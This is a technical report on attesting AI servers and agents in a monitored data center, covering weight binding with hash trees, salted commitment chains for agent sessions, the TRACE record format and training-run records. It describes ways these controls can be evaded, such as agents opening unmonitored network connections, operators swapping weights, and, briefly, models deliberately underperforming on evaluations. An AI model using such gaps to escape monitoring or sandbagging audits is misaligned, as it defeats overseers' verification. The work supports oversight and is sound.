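Meta filters WhatsApp's logs inside the virtual machine so that only approved kinds of log message come out, and the filter rules are part of the measured image. The verifier could use the same technique for the opposite purpose, to make sure that the request log stays on.

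Restricting the other two settings, tool calling and context length, limits an agent less. Turning off tool calling typically stops the server from formatting the model's requests for tools, but a program elsewhere can still read commands in the model's ordinary text and carry them out. The context length is the amount of text the model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly ten tokens per line, 200,000 tokens hold about 20,000 lines of code. With a lower limit, an agent could still work through the same code in parts and keep notes. Since customers need tool calling and long contexts for permitted work, the verifier would do better to allow both and insist on the other three settings.

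### Exact hashes or a range of settings

Exact hashes require a new reference value for every change to settings or code. Meta releases a new base image every week to pick up Linux kernel updates, and Hess and colleagues report that an image expires after three weeks, so about three images are valid at any time. If the verifier accepts four context lengths, three levels of log detail, and tool calling either on or off, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 configurations.

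- With the configuration's hash on the kernel command line, every pair of image and configuration has its own launch measurement, which makes 3 × 24 = 72 reference values.
- With a policy digest in its own field, the verifier keeps separate lists of images and configurations, which makes 3 + 24 = 27.
- With one policy that states the permitted range of each setting, there are 3 + 1 = 4.

A computer can produce 72 hashes instantly, so most of the work is again in approving changes. If a customer needs a fifth context length, the first two methods require a new approval, but the third does not if the length is within the range.

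With this flexibility, the verifier learns only that the settings are within the permitted ranges, and it has to review the code that enforces those ranges. It also has to consider how settings combine. Wide network access might be acceptable with a full log, and a sparse log might be acceptable on an isolated machine, but wide network access with a sparse log would let an agent do research elsewhere and leave little trace.

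A reasonable policy requires exact hashes for anything that can carry code, including containers, scripts, hardware tables and the kernel command line, and allows a range of values for numbers and switches. Meta's repairs roughly followed this approach, using a hash for the hardware tables and a list of permitted names and formats for the environment variables.

Phones running WhatsApp don't store reference values for individual images. They accept any image whose hash has a current signature from Cloudflare, and WhatsApp relies on researchers to examine the logged images later. Trail of Bits judged the system by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. Meta may withhold an image from outside researchers if it contains a confidential security fix, typically for up to 90 days. Since images expire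 after three weeks, such an image could expire before any of them see it. The risk of later discovery may deter a company that depends on its users' trust. But under an agreement on AI research, the optimizer would already exist by the time anyone discovered the code, so the verifier should approve images before they run.

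## Tying the report to particular model weights

A server normally reads its model weights from disk after launch, so the launch measurement is the same whichever model it loads. Approving an image before it runs therefore does not determine which model it will serve.

Developers often keep the weights out of the image on purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a loading program that contains nothing specific to one model, so that it can serve many models and rarely needs to change. Size is another reason. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used protected machines in Amazon's cloud that have no permanent storage and keep their files in memory. Starting such a machine can take several times as much memory as the image, so they had to send in the weights after launch.

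Naming the model in a configuration file is not enough to tie a report to particular weights, because labels can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. *Pythia* is a family of public models whose developers saved the weights at many points in training. The study *Lagged Coupling* (2026) required a different hash for every saved version. This check failed for Pythia-2.8B because two series of files with different labels had identical contents, apparently due to a copying error.

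### Four ways to bind the weights

| Method | Where the verifier finds the evidence | What happens if the operator supplies other weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the weights inside the image | Launch measurement | The launch measurement changes | A huge new image for every model |
| Put the root of a hash tree on the kernel command line | Launch measurement | The server cannot read them | Slower loading, and a restart for every model |
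| Have the measured server hash the weights | Report data or a runtime register | The server runs them, but reports a different hash | The server's code must hash exactly what it loads |
| Encrypt the weights and release the key only to an attested machine | The key service's log | The server may run them if it accepts unencrypted files | Someone must run the key service |

The launch measurement covers only what is in memory, which complicates what seems the simplest method, putting the weights inside the image. A 140 GB image would have to fit in memory at launch, or its disk would need its own hash tree. With large models, this method therefore tends to become the next one.

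### Checking every disk read with a hash tree

Checking a single hash of the whole weights file would not guarantee that the server loads the same weights it checked. The server would have to read all 140 GB to check the hash and then read the file again to load it, and a malicious hypervisor could change the disk between the two reads. Tinfoil (2026) gives this as its reason for not relying on signed model files alone.

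A hash tree makes it possible to check each small piece of data as the server reads it. The software that prepares the disk splits the data into blocks, hashes each one, packs the hashes into new blocks, and hashes those, repeating until one hash remains, called the root hash. Linux has a component for this called dm-verity.

1. The server asks the kernel for part of the weights file.
2. The kernel reads the block from disk and hashes it.
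3. It compares the result with the hash stored in the tree, then hashes the block that contains that stored hash, and so on up to the root.
4. If every comparison succeeds, the server gets the data. If one fails, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so does the read.

The operator can store the tree on the same untrusted disk as the weights, since any change to it would also cause a mismatch. Only the root hash needs protection. The Linux kernel documentation warns that nothing above the root hash authenticates it, so it must come from a trusted source, such as the kernel command line if the launch measurement covers it. The signed report then commits the machine to particular weights before it reads them.

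For example, a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB. With blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes of 32 bytes, each block of the tree holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes.

| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the weights | 267,029 |
| Hashes of the level above | 2,087 |
| Hashes of the level above | 17 |
| Top block, whose hash is the root hash | 1 |

The four levels of hashes take up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB. The extra storage is close to

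1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127

of the data, or about 0.8%, whatever the size of the model. A tree that joined only two hashes at a time would need 26 levels here. The kernel can also keep hashes it has already checked in memory, which saves it from climbing to the root for every block.

### Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies this to language models. It downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and packs the files into a read-only disk image. It then computes the root hash. Anyone can repeat these steps with a public model and compare the result with the attestation report. The inference server needs no changes, because the kernel does the checking.

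According to the company's own measurements, preparing a 549 MB model took 5 seconds, a 183 GB model took 4 minutes and 5 seconds, and a 554 GB model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. At that rate, the 140 GB example would take a little over three minutes. The tree added about 0.8% to the storage, which matches the calculated figure. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, but this delay occurs only when the server starts. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity is no longer involved and the model runs at full speed.

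Tinfoil's documentation describes an extra step, in which the command line contains the hash of a configuration file and that file contains the root hash. The documentation also says that customers can attach a writable encrypted disk, whose contents the measurement does not cover because Tinfoil regards them as data, not code. This exception would matter in the declared data center because an operator could keep a second set of weights on such a disk. The verifier would therefore have to confirm that the server loads model files only from the checked disk.

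### Letting the server report the hash

Restarting a machine for every new model is inconvenient for an operator with many models. Imamura describes an alternative in which an open-source server hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in report data, a runtime register or the kernel's log of files. The verifier can trust this hash if it has reviewed the server's code.

This method records which model the server loaded but does not block any model. A runtime register is a better place for the record than report data. If a server loads an approved model and later loads another, both hashes stay in the register's history, whereas report data contains only what the server puts in that report.

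The server must hash the same copy of the weights that it will use, or the gap between checking and loading returns. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) does this by hashing the weights once they are in GPU memory, which also suits systems that move data straight from disk to GPU. An ordinary CPU needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Spreading the work over a GPU made checking a model up to 269 times faster than on a CPU. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check is honest, so in the declared data center the checking code would have to be part of the measured software.

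### Sokolov's experiment with a model register

Sokolov used the register method in an experiment with an emulated security chip. A simulated start-up filled four registers, the last with a hash that stood for the model. The chip then signed the registers together with a hash computed from both the record of an AI agent's action and the verifier's random number. When Sokolov swapped the model's hash, the agent's own record still looked correct, and the change showed only in the register.

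However, Sokolov never hashed a real model. The value in the register was a made-up label, so the experiment skipped the difficult step of getting trusted software to hash the weights that actually run. The checking program also left out the manufacturer's certificates, and the action record was invented.

### Releasing a decryption key

Companies that own valuable models want to run the weights on someone else's machines without letting anyone copy them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common solution.

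1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service.
2. The protected program creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation report that contains the public half.
3. The key service checks the report against the measurements that the owner has approved.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it. Only that program can decrypt it.

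The key service can run in the cloud provider's system, on the model owner's machine, or inside the protected environment. The provider's system is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the access policy and obtain the weights. Running the service on the owner's machine avoids that risk, but the owner then has to secure the network connection and check attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong.

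In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for this exchange. The standard can also require a report from the GPU, and it lets the owner withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public demonstration, however, runs in one ordinary program with synthetic attestation reports, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

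The verifier needs to know that the approved software runs only certain weights, but key release shows only that those weights go exclusively to approved software. The operator of the declared data center may well have trained the models itself and kept unencrypted copies. Key release becomes useful to the verifier if the measured server accepts only weights that the released key decrypts, and if the operator does not have sole control of the key service. The service's log would then list every machine that received a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend such a log for security reasons, and suggest keeping the service offline between uses for especially risky models.

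### What else belongs to the model

The model may be different even if the hash of the main weights file is correct. Google (2025) describes tampering that ranges from slightly changing the weights to changing the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force lists several stages after training at which someone could substitute a model, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and deployment. The verifier should account for at least five other things.

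Adapters leave the main file's hash unchanged, so *H-CRSPV* (2026) proposes an identity that includes their settings, their weights and how they attach to the main model.

The **tokenizer** file determines how text becomes the numbered tokens that the model takes as input. With a different tokenizer, the same weights receive different numbers for the same prompt.

The server uses a **chat template** to combine the system prompt and the user's messages into one text. The template can also insert its own instructions, so someone could hide a system prompt in it.

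**Quantization.** Developers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 140 GB file to about 35 GB and gives it an unrelated hash. Schnabl and colleagues do the conversion inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the two hashes. A verifier who has approved the full model then knows that the smaller one was made from it, but not that the two behave the same.

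A hash tree checks only what the server reads from disk. If the server has a routine for receiving new weights over the network, the operator can later replace the model in GPU memory without changing the disk. The verifier has to look for such a routine in the source code. If there is one, the verifier can require that the developer remove it or that the server extend a runtime register with the new weights' hash before using them.

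A practical way to cover these files is a manifest, which lists each file with its hash. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a signature format that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets this way. Modelwrap packs the configuration into the same disk image as the weights. The verifier also has to check that no launch flag makes the server use a template or tokenizer other than the one in the manifest.

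### How two models can end up with the same hash

Even with a secure hash function, a developer can design a fingerprint that is the same for two different models. The usual mistake is to leave something out before hashing.

*Gleam* (2026) describes a system for sharing GPUs over a network, which stores pieces of models to avoid sending them twice. It identifies each piece by hashing only its first 1,024 bits, which hold 64 weights if each weight is 16 bits. In the tests, no two pieces above a minimum size had the same hash, and this may be good enough for a storage system that nobody is attacking. However, an operator who wanted to deceive a verifier could retrain a model while keeping the first 64 weights of each piece fixed, and every hash would stay the same.

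A hash of the weights can also miss a change in their order. One of Gan and Ghodsi's methods hashes each block separately and adds the results, which is fast because a GPU can do the additions in any order. But if two blocks had the hashes 12 and 45, the sum would be 57 whichever came first, so swapping two layers of a model would leave the total unchanged. Gan and Ghodsi therefore include each block's position in its hash. WhatsApp's folder hash had a similar flaw because it left out the file names.

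The same bytes can also represent different numbers. Four bytes might be two 16-bit weights or one 32-bit weight, and six weights might form a table with two or three rows. *H-CRSPV* therefore fixes the number of bits, the order of the bytes, the order of the weights and the length of the data, and gives each kind of data its own label before hashing. It also requires software to reject a list that repeats a name, because otherwise the checking program might read the first entry while the server loads the second.

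The opposite problem, a hash that changes when the weights have not, is less dangerous but more common. Sigstore's *model_signing* library hashes files or parts of files and cannot yet hash individual arrays of weights. If a developer saves the same weights in ten files instead of five, every file hash changes even though the model is identical. The verifier would then have to compare the two versions and approve the new hashes.

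### What the hash of secret weights shows

With a public model, the verifier can download the weights, compute the hash and study the model. If the weights are secret, the verifier has only the hash the operator supplies. Tinfoil points out that users can still confirm that they get the same model every time. They cannot tell from the hash what the model can do, or whether it is the one the operator described.

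The hash still commits the operator to a specific file, even while the model is secret. The verifier can count how many machines run the same model and notice when a new model appears. If the parties later agree to an inspection, the operator has to produce the exact file that ran, because no other file will match the hash. Until then, the verifier can tell whether the model has changed but has to rely on the operator's description of what it is.

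### Linking a secret hash to test results

Imamura's attestable audit can narrow this gap by testing the secret weights inside a TEE.

1. The operator loads the weights W into an auditing machine whose software anyone can inspect.
2. The software hashes W and runs the tests in a public configuration C, which gives the result V.
3. The chip signs a report whose report data is H(H(W) || C || V).
4. Later, a server in the data center reports the hash of the weights it has loaded.
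5. The verifier checks both reports and confirms that they contain the same hash of W.

The verifier learns how the running model performed on the tests without seeing its weights. One audit can cover every server that runs the same weights. If the manufacturer later withdraws its trust in the auditing machine's firmware, the operator has to repeat the audit.

If the server's code is secret too, the verifier also needs the report from an attestable build, which is a build run inside a TEE. The verifier checks that the build report and the audit report contain the same hashes of the source code and build settings, and that the running machine's measurement matches the one in the build report. The audit resembles property-based attestation, with a public testing program in place of the trusted third party.

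Imamura has built only a small part of this. The prototype runs inside an older Intel TEE and checks Python code for syntax errors and known kinds of security flaws. Imamura has not tried it on model weights. Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the auditing machine, because researchers have extracted signing keys from current chips with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

The main weakness is that developers can run many audits and show only the favorable ones. A report proves that one test gave one result, and does not rule out earlier failures. Imamura's remedy is for the verifier to prescribe the test configuration, which prevents the operator from choosing easy tests. But language models often give different answers to the same question, so the operator could also repeat a prescribed test until it went well. If a model has a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance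 of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The verifier could prevent this by fixing the random numbers the test uses, or by choosing the questions only after the operator publishes the hash of the weights.

### Tests on real language models

*Attestable Audits*, published a year before Imamura's paper, describes a similar scheme that Schnabl and colleagues tested on a language model. The model's developer and an auditor send encrypted files to the protected machine, so the developer does not see the test questions. The machine publishes the result together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. When the model is later deployed, the server stops if the weights do not match the audited hash. A public log of results makes it harder to hide bad ones, but the design does not address an operator who blocks the connection to the log.

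The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It had no protected GPU, so it ran a 4-bit version of the model on a protected CPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. Protected processing therefore cost about 48 times as much as processing on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give this factor as 21.7, which matches the ratio of the unprotected CPU cost to the GPU cost. They expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

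The 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. Part of the difference came from other settings. Still, if an agreement limits how capable a model may be, a compressed version could pass an audit while the full version in use exceeds the limit. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately do badly on evaluations, and a valid attestation report would not reveal this.

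McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report on a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, examined it on eight protected GPUs using Tinfoil's machines. The tools could read the model's internal activity as it ran, not just its answers. The GPUs' confidential mode made these runs 33% to 38% slower (33% for GLM-5.1). Most of the slowdown came from the examination tools, which make the CPU send the GPU many separate instructions over an encrypted link. In ordinary use, the confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by about 7%.

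These figures again come from the company that supplies the machines, and GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the evaluation did not have to keep them secret. It shows that outside auditors could examine a model of this size in a TEE with tolerable overhead. In the declared data center, the auditors would also have to report the hash of the weights they examined, so that the verifier could compare it with the hashes from the production servers. Otherwise the operator could submit one model for examination and run another.

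## Recording prompts, tool calls and outputs

The agent repairing a website and the agent designing optimizers run the same code and weights. They differ only in the text they receive and produce during a session, from the arrival of a task to the final answer. The server therefore has to record that text as the session runs, in a form the operator cannot change later.

### What a session depends on

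An agent works in a loop. The model reads a text and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a test. A program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before continuing. With the code and weights fixed, seven kinds of input determine what happens.

| Input | Example | When the server can commit to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a careful programmer" | At launch, if all sessions share it |
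| Tool definitions (descriptions of the tools the model may request) | Code editor, command line | At launch, if all sessions share them |
| Sampling settings (how the server picks each token) | How much randomness to allow | Permitted ranges at launch, exact values in each session |
| User's task | "Find out why the checkout page fails" | On arrival |
| Retrieved files | The shop's source code | When the server reads them |
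| Tool results | Output of a test | On arrival |
| Memory from earlier sessions | Notes the agent saved yesterday | When the server reads it |

An operator can fix some instructions in advance, as with WhatsApp's published prompt templates. When customers supply their own system prompts and tools, the server has to record them at the start of each session.

An agent's memory is easy to overlook. A task such as "continue with the plan in notes.md" could belong to either agent, and the verifier can tell which only by reading the notes. The record of the earlier session that produced the notes should therefore include them as an output, so that the verifier can trace the plan back to that session.

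A hash taken when the customer's request arrives may not match the text the model reads, because the server then applies a chat template, and many agent programs cut or summarize old text when the context is full. It is safer to record each item with a label for its type, along with the exact list of tokens that enters the model at each step.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server usually draws one at random. Sokolov points out that a commitment to an output is valid regardless of how the server chose the tokens, but nobody can reproduce the output without the sampling settings and the starting state of the random number generator. Recording both takes little space and keeps open the option of recomputing outputs later.

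### A salted commitment for each item

A commitment is a hash published now that fixes some data, so that someone can reveal the data later and others can check them. For each item, the server computes

c = H(salt || content)

where the salt is a fresh random number.

Without the salt, anyone who sees the hash of a short prompt can guess the prompt. Suppose a clinic's prompts always ask whether a certain patient has a certain disease. With a million possible names and a thousand diseases, there are a billion possible prompts. A single GPU can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so an attacker could find the prompt in about a second by hashing every candidate. Unsalted hashes would also reveal when two customers had sent the same text.

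With a secret salt of 32 bytes, the attacker would have to try up to 2^256 salts for each candidate, which is infeasible. The operator stores the salt with the text and reveals both to open the commitment. The verifier then hashes them and compares the result with the commitment. The operator cannot open the commitment to a different text, because it would need a second input with the same hash.

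All salts must have the same length. Otherwise, the salt 12 with the content 345 and the salt 123 with the content 45 would both give 12345 when joined, and one commitment would open to two texts.

### A three-step session

The server links the commitments with the same rule that a runtime register uses, but keeps a separate chain for each session:

h(t) = H(h(t−1) || c(t))

This example reuses the toy hash from the first section, which returns the remainder after division by 97. Two-digit numbers stand for the texts. The chain starts at 22, the hash of the configuration file in the earlier example. Here, that file contains the system prompt and tool definitions.

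| Step | Item | Text | Salt | c(t) | h(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: make train.py faster | 31 | 58 | 11 | 77 |
| 1 | Model's request to open train.py | 40 | 17 | 91 | 31 |
| 2 | Contents of train.py | 65 | 92 | 50 | 46 |
| 2 | Model's request to run a test | 08 | 33 | 10 | 51 |
| 3 | Test result | 74 | 26 | 55 | 14 |
| 3 | Final answer | 19 | 80 | 65 | **10** |

In the first row, joining 58 and 31 gives 5831, whose remainder is 11. Joining 22 and 11 gives 2211, whose remainder is 77. After the last row, the verifier sends the random number 43. The server joins 43 and 10 to get 4310, whose remainder is 42, and places 42 in the report data for the chip to sign. A real server would also include its public key, as Contrast does.

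The operator gives the verifier the six commitments without the texts. The verifier repeats the calculation and gets 42. Suppose the operator claims a month later that the task was text 32, an order to speed up a shop's sales forecast. With the same salt, the first commitment would be 12, the chain would end at 59 and the report data would be 91. If the operator instead left out the test result, the chain would end at 24.

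### What the signed value proves

A match shows that a server with the attested measurement committed to these items in this order before the chip signed the report. As with other report data, this holds only if the verifier has reviewed the code that wrote the data. Sokolov calls an ordinary agent log a self-report because every field comes from the software being checked.

In this example, the random number is added only at the end, so the session could be much older than the report. If the start time matters, the server can include an earlier random number from the verifier in the first value of the chain. The session must then have started after the verifier sent that earlier number and ended before the verifier received the report.

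The chain does not show what the recorded texts mean or whether the statements in them are true. The request about train.py is still ambiguous. If a tool falsely reports that a test passed, the server records the report as it was given.

### Keeping the record out of the server's reach

If the inference server maintains its own chain, an attacker who exploits a bug in the server can add false entries from then on. *EXIA*, which Huang, Kao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, addresses this with External-Input Attestation, putting the recorder in a more privileged part of the protected machine. AMD's processors divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. In the AMD version of EXIA, the recorder runs at the highest, the application two levels below it, and the operating system at the lowest.

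1. An outside program passes an input to the recorder.
2. The recorder copies it into memory that the operating system cannot access, hashes it and extends the chain.
3. The recorder sets a flag that marks the input as new.
4. The application checks the flag, reads the input and clears both. If the flag is missing, the application stops, because someone may be replaying an old input.
5. The user computes the same chain from the inputs she sent and compares it with the one that comes back with the response.

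The recorder hashes each input before the application reads it, so an input that takes over the application has already changed the chain, and the application cannot undo this. The recorder leaves out interruptions that the operating system can handle without altering the application's state. Their timing varies from run to run, so including them would make the final value impossible to predict.

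Huang and colleagues built one version for AMD's processors, with about 2,000 lines of trusted code, and another for Penglai, a TEE for the open RISC-V processor design. In their tests, the system defended against two demonstration attacks. It slowed training of a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model by 0.47% and common database commands by 0.29% to 1.38%. The largest slowdown was 18.3%, for running LeNet-5, a tiny image classifier, at the least favorable batch size.

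Recording text for a large language model should add proportionally less overhead, because the model does far more computation for each byte it processes. A context of 200,000 tokens is roughly 800 KB of text. A processor that hashes 500 MB a second would hash that text in under two milliseconds.

The present version of External-Input Attestation works only if the verifier knows the inputs. This suits someone who trains a model on a public dataset, or a user who checks her own requests. The verifier of the declared data center does not know what customers will type or what their tools will return, so it cannot compute the expected value in advance. It could still use the privileged recorder to collect commitments, and later check the texts the operator reveals against them. The recorder would have to cover outputs as well as inputs, and add salts, which Huang and colleagues do not need because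 their user already has the inputs.

The guarantee would also be weaker. For Huang and colleagues, a match means that the application received only the inputs its user intended. From a match here, the verifier would learn only that the operator has not edited the record, which could still contain inputs that broke the agreement.

### Signing many sessions at once

A hardware signature takes much longer than a hash, and a busy server may finish many sessions every second. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026) describes a way to use fewer hardware signatures. The protected program can create its own signing key and obtain one hardware report that attests to that key. The program then signs later statements with the key, which is much faster.

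It can also combine many results in a hash tree. For four customers A to D, with L as the hash of each customer's request and output, the chip signs only

root = H(H(L_A || L_B) || H(L_C || L_D))

Customer C receives L_C, L_D and H(L_A || L_B), and can recompute the root from them. If each L includes a salt, C learns nothing about the other customers' texts. In a tree of 1,024 sessions, each customer needs ten hashes besides its own. In the declared data center, the last value of each session's chain could replace L.

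The system lets several parties ask a language model about private data, such as patients' notes, without revealing the sensitive details. It hashes the copy of each input held in protected memory, so nobody can swap the input between hashing and use. A second model checks every output for private details, and a rewriting step removes any it finds. The TEE signs the second model's verdict together with a hash that identifies the output it checked.

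The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on an Intel server with an H100. The reported leakage of private details was negligible, and accuracy on two unrelated question sets fell by less than 6 percentage points. These results concern leakage from the model, so they are not evidence that the record would stay intact if the operator were dishonest.

The design would also need changes before an agent could use it. Its basic formula for committing to an input has no salt, and the verifier chooses the random number in the statement, so anyone who receives a commitment to a short input could guess the text. The statement about an output omits the sampling settings. It also covers only one model response, so an agent's session would need a chain to connect its steps.

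### The TRACE format

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for records of AI agents. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, leads the project. The Linux Foundation (2026), which took over the project's governance in August 2026, says OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, hosts the technical work. OPAQUE (2026) lists Microsoft as a founding collaborator, while TII (2026) calls it a supporter.

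AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, a preview version of the format, includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. A gateway called cMCP produces such records. It sits between an agent and its tools and uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* explains that the gateway runs in a TEE, checks every tool request against written rules, and adds the request and the decision to a hash chain.

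One signature covers the whole record, so nobody can alter a field afterwards without detection. Whether a field was true when it was signed depends on where the gateway got it.

| Field | Contents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Type of processor and launch measurement | Attested by the hardware |
| Signing key | Public key that checks the record | Tied to the TEE |
| Policy | Hash of the rules | Attested through report data, which measured software fills |
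| Tool transcript | Hash of the log and number of calls | Recorded by the gateway, for calls that pass through it |
| Model | Name, version and hash of the weights | Asserted, unless the machine that loads the weights attests their hash |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Asserted |
| Build provenance | Hash of the build and name of the builder | Stated by the build service |
| Appraisal | A verdict such as "affirming" | Stated by the verifier it names |

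The example gives a weights hash for a Claude model, but a gateway that handles only tool requests never has the weights, so it cannot hash them. The issue time is also just a number in the record, and in the example it corresponds to June 2025, while the public registry link contains a date in June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the illustration, but a valid signature would not reveal it.

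The policy field depends on the gateway's software. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the June 2026 page for the same program, claims that no code runs before the hardware report includes the rules' hash. But the gateway computes this hash, so some code must run first. AgenTrust's later, more careful description says the measurement happens before the gateway serves any requests.

The verifier also has to check how the gateway was running. In software mode, the gateway signs records without hardware evidence. In silent mode, it evaluates the rules but neither blocks nor logs anything. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) says that AgenTrust has validated its checking program against real AMD and Intel reports from cloud machines, but not yet against reports from a security chip.

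The version 0.2 transcript lists each call's tool, data class and decision, which keeps customers' text out of the record. This is too little information for the declared data center, because the checkout agent and the optimizer agent could both produce a list of permitted command-line calls. The verifier would also need commitments to the requests and results.

Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force propose other formats. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers messages, tool calls, system events and the model's written reasoning, which would give the verifier more to examine. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log with fields for the agent's identity, its actions and their outcomes. Either format could hold the contents of a session, but the verifier would still need attestation to know which software wrote the record.

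### Tools outside the protected machine

Siddique, who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, writes that TRACE's records currently stop at the gateway. They cover which tools the agent called, which rules the gateway had loaded, and the decision on each call under those rules. Attesting the tool server's response is planned.

For an agent that designs optimizers, the most important work may happen on another machine, outside the session record. The agent might send that machine the request "run experiment 12" and receive the reply "final loss 2.31". The session record would be the same whether the other machine copied the number from a file or trained a model on 500 GPUs for a week.

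The verifier can learn more if the other machine also keeps an attested record. Both machines would commit to the request and the reply, and the operator could open the matching commitments to show that they agree. The verifier could then follow the work from the agent's session to the training run. This is practical for machines inside the declared data center, but outside services such as search engines are unlikely to take part. For those services, the verifier can only limit which ones an agent may contact and record what comes back.

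Some calls may never reach the gateway, because an agent with a command line could write a program that opens its own network connection. Khare, writing about the experimental recording tool AgentTrace, notes that a process monitor cannot stop actions outside the process it controls. The operator therefore has to block every other route out of the machine, much as Meta removed the network interfaces from its virtual machines.

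The July 2026 version of MCP no longer requires sessions. Successive requests from one agent can reach different servers, so no single server necessarily sees the whole exchange. TRACE normally produces one record per session, although an operator can choose one per call. Separate records do not by themselves prove the order of the calls, so each request would have to carry the chain's last value to the next server.

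### Customers' private data

Prompts can contain medical notes, unpublished source code or legal advice. An operator that gave all its prompts to an inspector, perhaps one from a rival state, would lose customers and might break the law.

Salted commitments let the operator reveal one item at a time. To open only the test result in the worked session, the operator reveals the text 74 and the salt 26. The verifier takes the remainder of 2674, gets 55, and finds it in fifth place in the signed chain. The other five texts remain hidden. The verifier should choose which items to open after receiving the commitments, because otherwise the operator could prepare harmless examples.

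Selective opening still exposes some customers' text, and even an unopened record reveals how many tool calls a session contained and perhaps when they happened. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* addresses a similar leak, in which a model's response time reveals the length of its answer. Its model always generates a fixed number of tokens and discards the padding. Padding a long agent session this way would waste a lot of computation, so the parties might prefer to accept the leak.

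The alternative is to open the commitments only inside a TEE. Both parties review an examining program, which receives the texts and salts, checks them against the signed chain, and releases a short verdict. The TEE signs the verdict together with the session's last hash, so the operator cannot attach it to another session. The verifier can check every session without reading any, but it has to trust the program's verdicts. The operator has to make sure that the verdict cannot carry customers' secrets. A yes or no reveals at most one bit per session, but a written explanation could quote the prompt.

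Both methods require the operator to keep the texts and salts. If it deletes either, the commitment remains but nobody can open it. Customers may have a legal right to have their data deleted, and an operator could use privacy as an excuse to delete evidence. The agreement therefore needs a minimum storage period and a rule for missing items. Storage is cheap, since a million sessions a day at 800 KB each would take up 800 GB a day, or 72 TB over 90 days, which fits on a handful of large disks. Security is a bigger problem, because those disks would hold three months of customers' prompts in one place.

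## Recording training runs

When an agent tells another machine to "run experiment 12", the agent's session record contains only the request and the reply. To find out what experiment 12 was, the verifier needs a record of the training run itself, and the attestation report supplies very little of that record.

A measured inference server only turns weights and prompts into text, but a training framework is built to load its user's own code. A typical script defines the model's architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimizer, and the framework runs whatever the script contains. The input x in P(x) therefore includes whole programs, so a matching hash of P rules out almost nothing.

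For routine work, an operator can avoid this problem. In managed fine-tuning services such as OpenAI's, customers send data and receive access to the finished model, so a single image with a fixed script could serve every customer. But teams that develop new models need the general framework, and their scripts can also corrupt the record. A script usually runs in the same process as the framework, so it could replace the framework's recording function with one that reports false hashes. The recorder therefore has to run where the script cannot modify it, as EXIA's privileged recorder does.

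### Two runs from one image

Suppose two jobs in the declared data center start from the same measured image. One adapts a chat model to a shop's support messages. The other is a sweep, a batch of short runs that differ in a few settings, to compare AdamW, a standard optimizer, with three new ones written by an agent. The sweep tests each of the four optimizers with three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and two random seeds, making 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 runs.

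| | Routine fine-tune | Optimizer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | c41f… | c41f… |
| CPU and GPU firmware | current | current |
| Starting weights | the shop's chat model | random |
| Script | standard example script | the same script plus `update.py` |
| Configuration | AdamW, one learning rate | four optimizers, three learning rates |
| Data | 50,000 support messages | public web text |
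| Seeds | one | the same two for every optimizer |
| Final weights | in use on the support server | not kept |
| Number of runs | 1 | 24 |

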